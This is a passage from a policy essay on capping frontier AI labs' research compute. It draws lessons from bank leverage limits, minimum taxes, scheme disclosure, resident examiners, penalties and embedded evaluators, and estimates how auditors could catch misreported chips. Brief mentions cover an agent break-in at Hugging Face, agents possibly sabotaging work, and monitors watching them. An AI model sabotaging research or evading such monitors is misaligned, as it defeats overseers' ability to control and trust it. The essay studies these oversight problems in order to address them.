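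Still, American banks had faced a simple leverage limit since 1981, and the ratio remained informative after more than 25 years as a target. Few measures that banks calculate themselves have remained as informative.

### A shift to riskier bonds

A leverage limit requires the same capital for a government bond as for a risky corporate one. At 3%, $100 million of either requires $3 million of capital. A bank that has reached the limit can therefore earn more from the same capital by replacing safe bonds with risky ones.

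Regulators have worried about this since at least 1987, when Paul Volcker, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, gave it as a reason to move from the 1981 limit to risk weights. After the financial crisis, evidence that large banks were understating their risk led regulators to bring back a leverage limit, the Basel leverage ratio, alongside the risk weights. The American version is the supplementary leverage ratio.

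Choi, Holcomb and Morgan (2018), in *Bank Leverage Limits and Regulatory Arbitrage*, compared the 15 banks that the new rule covered with the next 18 largest, which it did not. After regulators settled how to calculate exposure in September 2014, yields on the covered banks' securities rose by 0.43 percentage points relative to those of the other banks, which suggests that the covered banks were taking more risk. The banks closest to the limit also increased their holdings of high-yield securities by 8%, so they were buying risky bonds as well as selling safe ones. The shift began more than three years before the rule took effect in 2018.

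The limit achieved its immediate aim, as the banks closest to it raised their ratio of capital to assets by about 1.26 percentage points. But Choi and colleagues found no clear change in the risk of default. By some market measures, covered banks appeared to have become riskier, while share prices at the most constrained banks became less volatile. The extra capital may have roughly offset the risk from the riskier bonds.

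A crude limit on AI research could have a similar effect. If all of a lab's research chips counted equally toward the limit, the lab would probably cut safety experiments first.

### A minimum tax on profits anywhere

Governments have applied the same idea to the location of profit. Detailed tax rules decide which country a company's profit belongs to, and structures like the Double Irish exploited them. The 15% global minimum tax, which many countries began to apply in 2024, makes the answer matter less. It covers groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. If such a group pays less than 15% in some country, governments can collect the difference:

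top-up tax = (15% − effective rate in that country) × (profit there − an allowance for staff and equipment)

Suppose a corporate group books $100 million of profit on an island with no corporate tax, where it has no staff or equipment. The group owes $15 million. The island can collect this tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can, followed by other countries where the group operates. Officials do not have to show that the profit belongs elsewhere.

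This gave low-tax countries a reason to raise their own rates, since another government would otherwise collect the tax. Ireland introduced a 15% minimum for large groups in 2024, and Bermuda introduced a 15% corporate tax in 2025. The group that once saved tax by running an Irish company from Bermuda now has much less to gain from doing so.

Governments can still compete through subsidies. If a company earns $100 million, pays $15 million in tax and gets $5 million back as an ordinary tax credit, its effective rate is 10% and it owes a $5 million top-up. If the credit meets certain conditions, including that the government will pay it in cash, the rules count it as income instead. The effective rate is then $15 million divided by $105 million, or 14.3%, and the top-up is $750,000. So even this floor depends on how the government's subsidy is classified.

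### Weakened by lobbying

A limit that is hard to game can still be weakened, because a company that can't get around the limit has more reason to lobby to have it loosened.

The American leverage ratio is an example. The largest banks had to meet an "enhanced" version, set at 5% for the whole group and 6% for its deposit-taking subsidiaries. Bloomberg's *US Regulators Relax Key Bank-Capital Rule Tied to Treasuries* (2025) reports that the banks complained it limited their trading in US government bonds. Regulators proposed easing it in June 2025 and made the change final on November 25, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue final rule to modify certain regulatory capital standards* (2025).

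The requirement is now 3% plus half of a surcharge based on the bank's importance to the financial system. For subsidiaries, the addition can't exceed 1%. The new rule took effect on April 1, 2026, though banks could adopt it from January. A bank with $2 trillion of exposure and a 2% surcharge used to need $100 billion in capital under this requirement and now needs $80 billion. But if its risk-weighted requirement is $95 billion, it can reduce its capital by only $5 billion.

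That helps explain why the overall effect looks small. In a Federal Reserve staff memo, *Final rule to modify the enhanced supplementary leverage ratio standards*, Aiken, Hewko and colleagues (2025) estimate that capital requirements for the largest banking groups fell by $13 billion, or less than 2%. The requirements for their subsidiaries fell by $219 billion, but almost all of that capital must stay somewhere in the group.

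The regulators had a good argument. They had meant the ratio to be a backstop, but it had become the main limit for many banks and gave them a reason to choose riskier assets. Choi and colleagues' results support this. Opponents replied that the change would make the banks less safe without helping the bond market. Aiken and colleagues concede that banks could now borrow more against risks that the risk weights miss, since some bonds with a zero weight are not entirely safe.

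A backstop is particularly easy to lobby against, because a company can call it unnecessary if it rarely binds and say it is no longer a backstop if it binds often.

The output floor has been harder to implement. OSFI, the Canadian bank regulator, describes it in its *Basel III Capital Floor Technical Note* as protection against aggressive modelling. According to *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks*, the Basel Committee expected the floor to constrain almost a quarter of banks by 2028, compared with 6% at the end of 2021. But in February 2025 OSFI postponed raising its own floor above 67.5% until further notice.

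American regulators included the 72.5% floor in a July 2023 proposal that would have raised large banks' capital requirements considerably. The banks campaigned hard against the proposal, and the regulators never finalised it. The regulators were working on a replacement in 2026, but no final version appears to have been published as of early December. Current American law requires the largest banks to meet their capital requirements under standardised risk weights as well as under their own models, which is effectively a floor of 100%.

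The minimum tax also lost some of its reach. In 2025 Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied certain top-up taxes to American companies. It dropped the idea after the G7 governments agreed in June to exempt corporate groups with American parent companies from the top-up taxes that other countries could charge on profits earned outside their own borders. More than 140 countries and territories accepted the arrangement in January 2026.

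American groups must still pay any top-up tax that a country charges on profits booked there. They also face an American minimum tax on foreign profits, which officials cite as a reason for the exemption. But that tax is based on a group's average tax rate across all its foreign profits. A group that earns $100 million taxed at 30% in one country and $100 million untaxed in another pays an average of 15%, which is generally enough to satisfy the American rule. Under the global rule, it would owe another $15 million.

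### A cap on all research

For an AI lab, the closest equivalent of a leverage ratio is a cap on all research computing, with no exemption for safety research. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof proposes an annual cap on each company's research computing, a tax that rises as the company approaches the cap, and a separate limit on any single training run as a backstop. The annual cap would cover failed experiments and computing that the company buys from others to help its research.

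Under the 15% cap, the example lab plans to use 150,000 chips for capabilities research and 110,000 for safety and other research. A regulator could add a 26% cap on all research combined. The lab could still label capabilities work as safety research, but its total research could not exceed 260,000 chips. If all of them went to capabilities, the worst case, software progress would be about 1.28 times as fast as under honest compliance, by Greenblatt's formula and assuming the same research labour.

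Lowering the total to 20% would limit the relabelling to 50,000 chips. But an honest lab that used its full capabilities allowance would have to give up 60,000 chips of safety and other research. A tighter backstop always involves this trade-off. felipecalerof suggests raising the cap for labs that get approval for a case that faster progress would be safe. This would encourage safety research, but it would also bring back the judgement that a simple limit is meant to avoid.

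An auditor can estimate a lab's research computing by subtracting the computing used to serve customers from the total, so a lab would be tempted to report research as customer use. The auditor can roughly check the customer figure against revenue. At $2 per chip per hour, the 560,000 chips that the example lab reports for customers cost about $9.8 billion a year. If customers pay much less than that, the lab should have to explain why, though it might truthfully answer that many of its users don't pay.

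The cap would also apply to each company separately, so labs could still learn from published research and from one another. If only the leading labs were large enough to reach the cap, the labs behind them would catch up.

### A cap on each training run

A limit on single runs would be a poor main limit, because felipecalerof puts final training runs at only about a tenth of research computing. The other nine-tenths, which includes most of the experiments that produce better methods, could continue. The one-tenth figure rests mainly on an estimate for one lab in one year.

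It is more useful as a backstop. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, 150,000 of them running for 90 days perform:

150,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 4.7 × 10^26 operations

The 15% cap alone would let the example lab put its whole allowance into one such run. A limit of 10^26 operations per run would prevent that, but would allow a run on a tenth of the chips. The limit would also slow the search for new methods somewhat, since some work only in large models.

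A large training run should also be harder to disguise as serving customers than thousands of small experiments, because it ties many chips closely together for weeks. This is less true of reinforcement learning, where the chips spend much of their time running the model on practice problems, which looks a lot like serving customers.

The limit would directly hinder little safety research, since most safety experiments don't involve training a frontier model. But researchers couldn't study problems that appear only above the limit until someone raised it.

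### A minimum share for customers

The AI Futures Project's proposed 70% minimum for outside customers puts the burden of proof on the lab. Any computing power that the lab can't prove is serving customers doesn't count toward the minimum. The example lab would have 300,000 chips left, or about 230,000 after allowing for idle machines. Without a separate minimum for safety, it could use all of them for capabilities.

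At 100%, the rule becomes a pause, because any chip that isn't serving customers must sit idle and the lab can't train a frontier model. The AI Futures Project suggests this as a temporary measure because the government could impose it with almost no preparation. If penalties are harsh, interviews with whistleblowers might be enough to check compliance, though the group would prefer auditors inside the company.

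Some progress would continue. A lab could stockpile training data beforehand, and its engineers could keep finding ways to run existing models with less computing power. The lab would also have to find customers for all those chips, probably by cutting prices, which would make it cheaper for outsiders to use its models for their own AI research.

A literal 100% would leave the lab no computing for its own safety research. It might even stop the classifiers that check customers' requests for misuse, unless the rule counted them as part of customer service. The group would like some safety research to continue during a pause, but exempting it would bring back the problem of distinguishing it from capabilities research.

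The table shows what the example lab could do under each rule alone if it used every permitted chip for capabilities. The table counts the misuse classifiers as customer service.

| Rule | Capabilities chips | Safety and other research |
|---|---|---|
| 15% capabilities cap, honestly followed | 150,000 | 110,000 |
| 26% cap on all research | 260,000 | None |
| 70% minimum for customers | 230,000 | None |
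| 100% minimum for customers | None | None |
| Nine-month age limit | No limit | No limit, but with older models |

### Only old models

The AI Futures Project's nine-month age limit still requires an auditor to decide what counts as AI research. A simpler, cruder rule would ban a lab from using newer models internally for anything except testing them. The auditor would then need only a model's date and a log of who used it. The lab's lawyers and accountants would also have to use older models, which would be inconvenient but not a serious problem.

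This prevents a new model from immediately helping to build its successor, whatever the lab calls the work. But it doesn't limit chips, so the example lab could return to using 660,000 chips for capabilities research and run as many copies of its old agents as it liked. At the extreme, the government could ban AI from AI research entirely, though people could still do the research themselves.

Safety researchers would lose access to the best research assistants for nine months. The lab also couldn't use its newest model to watch older agents for sabotage, although a more capable monitor might catch more of it.

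### Efficiency gains

None of these limits prevents researchers from finding a good idea that needs little computing power. felipecalerof mentions an innovation from outside the leading companies, FlashAttention, which is a faster way to perform one of the main calculations in a language model.

Suppose engineers halve the computing power that the example lab's agents need, so that the lab can run twice as many agents on the same chips. By Greenblatt's formula, software progress becomes about 1.46 times as fast if agents do all the research work. The lab still reports 150,000 chips, and a regulator would have to cut the allowance to about 102,000 chips to cancel the gain.

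A fixed cap therefore gets looser over time, even if nobody evades it or lobbies against it. The regulator would have to keep lowering it in response to measured capabilities, and labs could oppose each reduction.

### If a lab can't evade the cap

No lab has yet had to follow such a cap, so the expectation that labs would lobby to loosen it is based on precedents in banking and tax. A lab could cite a shrinking American lead over China, much as banks cited the government bond market, and the argument would be serious. The AI Futures Project puts that lead at about four to eight months, and estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American labs stopped.

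The group thinks one advantage of simple limits is that outsiders could catch officials bribed by a company to ignore a breach more easily than they could catch a biased risk assessment, because the number is either over the limit or it isn't. This helps against secret favours but not against an open decision to change the limit, such as the one American bank regulators completed in five months.

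Loosening a research cap could also have more sudden effects than loosening a bank's. Chips keep improving and researchers keep finding better methods while the cap is in force, so a lab could make unusually fast progress once it ended. felipecalerof calls this an overhang. If the example lab went back from 150,000 capabilities chips to 660,000, its software progress would nearly double, even with the same labour and without any better methods it had saved up.

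felipecalerof suggests setting a path for the limits in advance, which would apply unless someone overrode it. Labs would then have to win a change instead of merely delaying a decision. Canada's output floor also had a timetable, though, and its regulator suspended it with one announcement. A legislature could make that harder by writing the timetable into law, but the regulator would then find it harder to tighten the cap when AI research became more efficient.

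## Disclosure, resident examiners and penalties

A lab can get around even a simple limit by misreporting a total, so someone has to notice the misreporting. Tax disputes took about eight years from the scheme to the final ruling, and officials often didn't know at first that the scheme existed. Governments have tried to find out sooner by making advisers report new schemes, putting officials inside banks, and rewarding or threatening people who already know.

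### Reporting a scheme within five days

British tax officials used to discover tax schemes mainly by reading tax returns, which could arrive more than a year after the transaction. Since August 2004, sellers of certain kinds of tax scheme have had to describe each one to the tax authority within five days of offering it to clients. A company that designs a scheme for its own use has 30 days from the first transaction. The authority gives each scheme a number, which every client must put on their tax return.

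The promoter's duty to disclose a scheme depends on hallmarks, such as an unusually high fee or a wish to keep the details from competitors. These are easier to check than the scheme's purpose, and the promoter doesn't have to admit that the scheme is abusive.

Early reports let the government act quickly. In December 2004 ministers announced that any future law against schemes for avoiding tax on pay would apply from that day, whatever form the scheme took. In February 2012, after Barclays had disclosed two schemes, the Treasury announced a law to block both and backdated part of it to the previous December. The Treasury estimated that about £500 million in tax was at stake.

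Promoters reported several hundred schemes a year at first. By 2012 the figure was a little over 100 a year, according to the National Audit Office, which audits British government spending. The fall could mean that promoters were inventing fewer schemes or reporting fewer, and there is evidence of both. Some promoters obtained a barrister's opinion that their scheme had no hallmark, which gave them an excuse not to report it. Others sold a scheme to as many clients as they could before the law changed, then sold a slightly different version. Some told clients that the scheme's number meant the tax authority had approved it.

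The maximum fine for not reporting a scheme rose to £1 million in 2011, and Parliament gave the tax authority new powers over high-risk promoters in 2014. The tax authority's estimate of the tax lost to schemes sold mainly to individuals then fell from about £1.5 billion a year to around £0.5 billion by the early 2020s. Reporting can't account for the whole fall, because the rule that makes users pay disputed tax before the dispute is settled also began in 2014.

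The American system relies more on naming particular schemes. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) publishes a description of a "listed transaction", and anyone who uses it, or something substantially similar, has to report it. In December 2016 the IRS listed a scheme in which investors bought shares of a partnership that owned land. The partnership gave up the right to build on the land, and each investor used an inflated valuation to claim a charitable deduction worth several times the investment. Deductions still rose, from about $6 billion for 2016 to about $9 billion for 2018. In 2022 the Tax Court set the listing aside because the IRS had issued it without public notice and comment, the same fault that invalidated the regulation against Liberty Global. Congress restricted the deduction that December.

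The IRS knew about the scheme for six years before the law changed. A reporting rule therefore needs to come with a power to act on the reports.

No law yet requires AI labs to report new ways of complying with a research limit, so we can only guess the effect of such a law from similar rules in tax. The hallmarks could be events that a lab's own staff would recognise, such as a change in how the lab classifies jobs or converts chips, a contract under which a supplier delivers research results, or the training of an old model on a new model's answers. In the distillation example, the lab had its improved old model by March 15. If the lab had to report within five days and the regulator stopped the arrangement on receiving the report, the lab would gain five days, compared with 17 if the regulator ordered it to stop on April 1.

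A lab would try to design around the hallmarks, as promoters of tax schemes did. But a regulator supervising half a dozen labs could read every report carefully, because it would receive far fewer than a tax authority, which gets them from a whole industry of advisers.

### Examiners with desks in the bank

American regulators keep teams of examiners permanently inside the largest banks. The examiners attend meetings, read internal risk reports, question managers and test samples of loans, so they don't have to wait for the bank to publish anything. If they find a weakness, the regulators can lower the bank's confidential rating, restrict its business or order it to correct the problem.

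The effect of examiners is hard to measure because regulators send more of them to banks that already look risky. The economists John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche found a case in which the number of examiners changed for a reason unrelated to risk. In 1983 the regulator of savings and loan associations, which took deposits and mostly made home loans, moved its office for Texas and four neighbouring states from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of the supervisory staff chose not to move, and examinations fell by roughly a third while the rules stayed the same.

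Kandrac and Schlusche compared the associations in those five states with similar lenders elsewhere. The less supervised associations grew faster, moved into riskier property lending and failed more often. Because a property boom and bust in Texas could have caused some of these differences, they also compared the associations with commercial banks in the same states, which had a different supervisor. The study is unusually good evidence that examiners matter, though it concerns the loss of ordinary examinations at small lenders rather than resident teams at large ones.

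Large teams of examiners can still miss things. In 2012 about 110 federal examiners worked at JPMorgan, but none sat in the Chief Investment Office, whose new model had halved its reported risk. The bank omitted important data about the office from its routine reports, and its main supervisor learned from the press how large the trades were.

### Capture, on tape

Examiners who spend years in a bank may come to see its business as its managers do, which economists call capture. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to study why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. Employees he interviewed described a culture of deference, and one said that within three weeks of starting they "saw the capture set in".

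Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in 2011 as an examiner at Goldman Sachs and secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published parts of the recordings in 2014. One deal discussed in the recordings was close to pure creative compliance. The Spanish bank Santander had to meet a European capital requirement, and Goldman agreed to hold some shares in Santander's Brazilian subsidiary temporarily for a fee. Segarra's superior called the deal "legal but shady". The examiners asked Goldman for more information, but the New York Fed did not stop the deal.

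Segarra also concluded that Goldman had no proper firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and said that her superiors pressed her to soften the finding. The New York Fed fired her after seven months. It denied that the finding was the reason, and a court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding who was right. Her recordings show examiners who spotted an arrangement quickly but had no rule for stopping it and no desire to, though one examiner's recordings can't show how common such deference was.

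Sumit Agarwal and three other economists found broader evidence of leniency. State and federal regulators take turns examining many American banks on a fixed schedule, so the economists could compare their ratings of the same bank. Federal examiners lowered ratings about twice as often as state examiners. This is a reason to rotate examiners and to have more than one body do the examining.

### Compliance departments that look right

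Regulators can also ask a company to police itself and reward it for doing so. American law reduces or removes a company's liability for an employee's offence if the company had an "effective" compliance programme. This policy is based on the idea that such programmes reduce misconduct, but Krawiec argued in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that little evidence supported it.

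The signs of a good compliance programme, such as a code of conduct, training and a reporting line, are easy to copy. A court can see whether they exist but can hardly tell, after an offence, whether they worked. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, one failure does not by itself prove that a programme was ineffective. A company that profits from an offence can therefore set up a programme, keep the profit and face a smaller penalty if caught, which weakens the law's deterrent effect. The law also becomes more expensive, because honest companies have to pay for the same programme or risk harsh treatment in court.

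Krawiec traces the problem to vague laws. Companies, and the lawyers and consultants who sell compliance, have the most at stake, and they later settle what those laws mean in practice. The advisers McBarnet describes worked on tax law in the same way. Krawiec accepts that most managers probably want to prevent offences, and doesn't claim that every form of cooperation with regulators fails.

A legislature might reduce a lab's penalty if it had a pacing committee, staff training and an internal hotline. The example lab could fund all three with what it spends on computing in a few minutes, and still classify doubtful jobs in its own favour. A reduction based on results, such as a low error rate in an outside audit, would be harder to earn without complying.

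### What a penalty has to exceed

In 1998 a tax partner at KPMG recommended not registering a tax shelter with the IRS, after comparing the fees from selling it with the penalty for not registering. An average deal would bring the firm $360,000 in fees and the penalty would be at most $31,000, so the firm would keep most of the fees even if it were certain to be caught.

Congress raised the penalties in 2004. A promoter who fails to report a listed transaction now owes $200,000 or half the fees, whichever is more, and the share rises to three-quarters if the failure is deliberate. In 2005 KPMG admitted wrongdoing over its tax shelters and paid $456 million. The big accounting firms largely stopped selling shelters of this kind, but the penalties, prosecutions and bad publicity came so close together that nobody can say which of them caused the change.

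Since 2017, a British adviser who enables an abusive tax scheme that later fails has owed a penalty equal to the fee, which only takes back the adviser's gain. An adviser who expects officials to catch one scheme in four would still profit on average unless the penalty were at least four times the fee.

The gap is wider under existing AI laws. California's SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the example lab secretly used 60,000 extra chips for capabilities research, renting them at $2 an hour each would cost $1 million in a little over eight hours. The penalty for a breach would be a negligible expense for the lab, and as the substance-over-form cases show, creative compliance may not be a breach.

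Personal liability may work better. Peter Koudijs and two colleagues studied bankers in New England between 1867 and 1880, when a banker could lose personal wealth if the bank failed. New marriage laws protected the property of wives who married after a certain date, so a banker's wedding date determined how much of the family's wealth was at risk. Banks whose managers had married under the new laws borrowed more, and lost more in the depression of the 1870s.

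American chief executives have had to certify their companies' financial reports personally since 2002, and knowingly certifying a false report can lead to prison. Dean and Larsen want compute reports moved into financial filings so that executives face similar liability. They expect executives who might otherwise misreport unknowingly to order internal checks. They say liability would not address executives willing to deceive, staff who conspire without the executives' knowledge, or measures that drift in the company's favour without any deception.

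### Paying the people who know

Since 2006, the IRS has paid informants 15% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. Bradley Birkenfeld, a banker at the Swiss bank UBS, told American authorities how it helped clients hide money. UBS paid $780 million in 2009 and handed over the names of thousands of clients. Birkenfeld went to prison for his own part in the scheme and received $104 million from the IRS in 2012.

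Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied large American corporate frauds and found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where informants can earn a share of the money recovered if the government was defrauded, but only 14% in other industries. Other differences between health care and those industries could also contribute to the gap. Jaron Wilde found in 2017 that after employees made whistleblowing complaints, their companies became less aggressive in accounting and tax relative to similar companies, for at least two years.

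IRS awards commonly take around ten years, because the IRS pays only after it has collected the tax and the taxpayer can no longer appeal. An AI regulator would need to pay much sooner. It would also have no unpaid tax to collect, but it could pay awards from fines instead. If it fined the example lab the annual rental cost of the 60,000 chips, about $1.05 billion, a 15% award would be $158 million.

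The award may need to be large, since many lab employees hold shares that would lose value in a scandal. But the signatories of the Pacing the Frontier letter suggest that some employees need protection more than payment. An award for reporting lawful but abusive arrangements would matter most, because an employee who reports creative compliance under an ordinary whistleblower law may find that no offence was committed.

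### Evaluators inside AI labs

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators lasting, "employee-like access", and compared these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Until then, outsiders had mostly tested finished models just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Pre-release tests would also miss a breach of a waiting period, since a lab can use a model for research long before releasing it to customers.

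Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR had begun work on these terms. Six METR employees have desks and equipment at Anthropic and access to its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, but it cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and weaker rights to publish.

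OpenAI followed a month later. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed task. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's alignment tests. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work.

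| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Resident bank examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six, with no end date announced | Six, for four months | Dozens, permanently |
| Access | Close to an employee's | Selected models, records and staff, within an agreed scope | The bank's books and records, by law |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | The bank has no say |
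| Publication | METR publishes its assessments | Two reports, which can explain how redactions affect them | Ratings and most findings stay secret |
| Power to order changes | None | None | Yes |

Examiners have the authority to act against a firm, while evaluators can only publicize what they find. Segarra's colleagues could have acted against the Santander deal but could not tell the public about it. If Anthropic were evading a cap, METR could tell the public, unless the evidence was confidential, but could not make the company stop.

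METR's first results under close access show both the value and the limits of that access. Its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research began in August, before the October announcement, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment and held around 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic redacted heavily, arguing that the evidence could help other developers go faster, but METR could at least publish a table describing what was missing.

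Access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In August the company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version the company put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was accurate, or at least defensible, but more reassuring than the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

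Under OpenAI's terms, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so. If an engineer told an evaluator over lunch that a team had relabelled its experiments, the evaluator, without matching records, could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. The tribunal in the Jersey tax case relied on this kind of informal evidence.

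Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI were disputing the scope of Apollo's work. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment to cover "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation. Researchers had already told NPR that the programme fell far short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Nobody outside the two organisations can yet tell who is right about the agreement. But a company that can narrow an assessment by interpreting its scope can comply creatively with any rule that merely requires an assessor.

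Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and only as much authority as Anthropic allows. METR has disclosed these ties and that it shares a research centre with some lab employees. It is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic, though AI companies give it free use of their models. This makes it more financially independent than an auditor paid by its client. The objection about authority is harder to answer without a law, and Amodei now wants legislation to require embedded evaluators.

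### How an auditor would check a compute report

None of the announced assessments checks a compute cap, because no lab has one. Lifland says the auditor's job is to confirm both that the chips the auditor can see did what the company says and that there are no other chips.

To find hidden chips, the auditor would start with purchase records, leases, cloud bills and electricity meters. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the server and cooling, so 60,000 of them would need about 84 megawatts, which is difficult to hide from a power company. The auditor would then compare the inventory with the job logs. If the example lab's logs and idle time accounted for only 316 million of its 336 million chip-hours in a two-week period, about 60,000 chips would be missing from the report.

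A lab might also split a large job among several cloud accounts so that no piece looked significant. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, by Seferis and Fist, presents a method for detecting this from information that cloud providers can realistically observe.

Chips logged under the wrong heading are harder to detect, because electricity use and invoices look the same whatever the research is for. The auditor would draw jobs at random and read the code, data and conversations behind them. Suppose 60,000 of the 850,000 chips that the example lab leaves outside its capabilities category are really doing capabilities work. A random sample of 30 jobs, weighted by computing power, would have about an 11% chance of including none of that work. If auditors recognise only half of the mislabelled jobs they draw, the chance of missing all of them is 34% in one period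 and about 1% over four.

Reading every agent transcript would cost an auditor too much. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR used AI to study about 1,300 agent transcripts and a mass of file fragments after the Hugging Face break-in. This cost roughly $400,000, or about $300 per transcript. At that rate, auditing a lab whose agents produced 100,000 equally long transcripts a day would cost $30 million a day. METR's staff also had to worry about whether the AI doing the reading was reliable.

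Engineers are working on checks that need less trust. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes recording traffic on a data centre's network and examining it on isolated machines, for instance by rerunning part of a computation to see whether it gives the declared result. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, says in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that these tools are not ready to deploy. They are meant mainly for use between rival countries. A domestic auditor can question staff and read their code, but rerunning a computation still wouldn't settle whether it counted as safety research.

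### Six per cent of what?

In the summary of their proposal, Dean and Larsen don't name the quantity of which their 6% auditing error is a percentage. All the computing power a lab uses is the most natural reading, because their disclosures express every category that way. The choice matters a great deal to the example lab:

| If the error is 6% of | Undetected capabilities chips | Total capabilities chips | Speed of software progress, same labour |
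|---|---|---|---|
| All computing power | 60,000 | 210,000 | 1.16 |
| Everything reported as something other than capabilities | 51,000 | 201,000 | 1.14 |
| Reported capabilities research | 9,000 | 159,000 | 1.03 |

The last column uses Greenblatt's formula to compare the lab with one that honestly keeps to 150,000 chips. On the first reading, the lab would progress 1.4 times as fast if research labour grew in proportion.

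Random mistakes would matter less, because they would partly cancel over a year of fortnightly reports. A lab that had found a kind of misclassification the auditor couldn't recognise would use it in every report, and the error would always favour the lab. The 6% is also untested, because no auditor has tried the procedure at a frontier lab. One way to measure the real figure would be to have a few employees misclassify a known amount of work, without warning the auditor, and count how much the auditor found.

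A regulator could allow for the error by lowering the reported cap from 15% to 9%. A lab that hid another 60,000 chips would reach only 150,000 in total. An honest lab would have 90,000 and progress about 21% more slowly than under the original cap, so the lower cap would penalise it for other labs' dishonesty. The regulator could soften this by raising each lab's cap as the auditor's measured error for that lab fell. The example lab would gain 10,000 chips for every percentage point by which it reduced the error.
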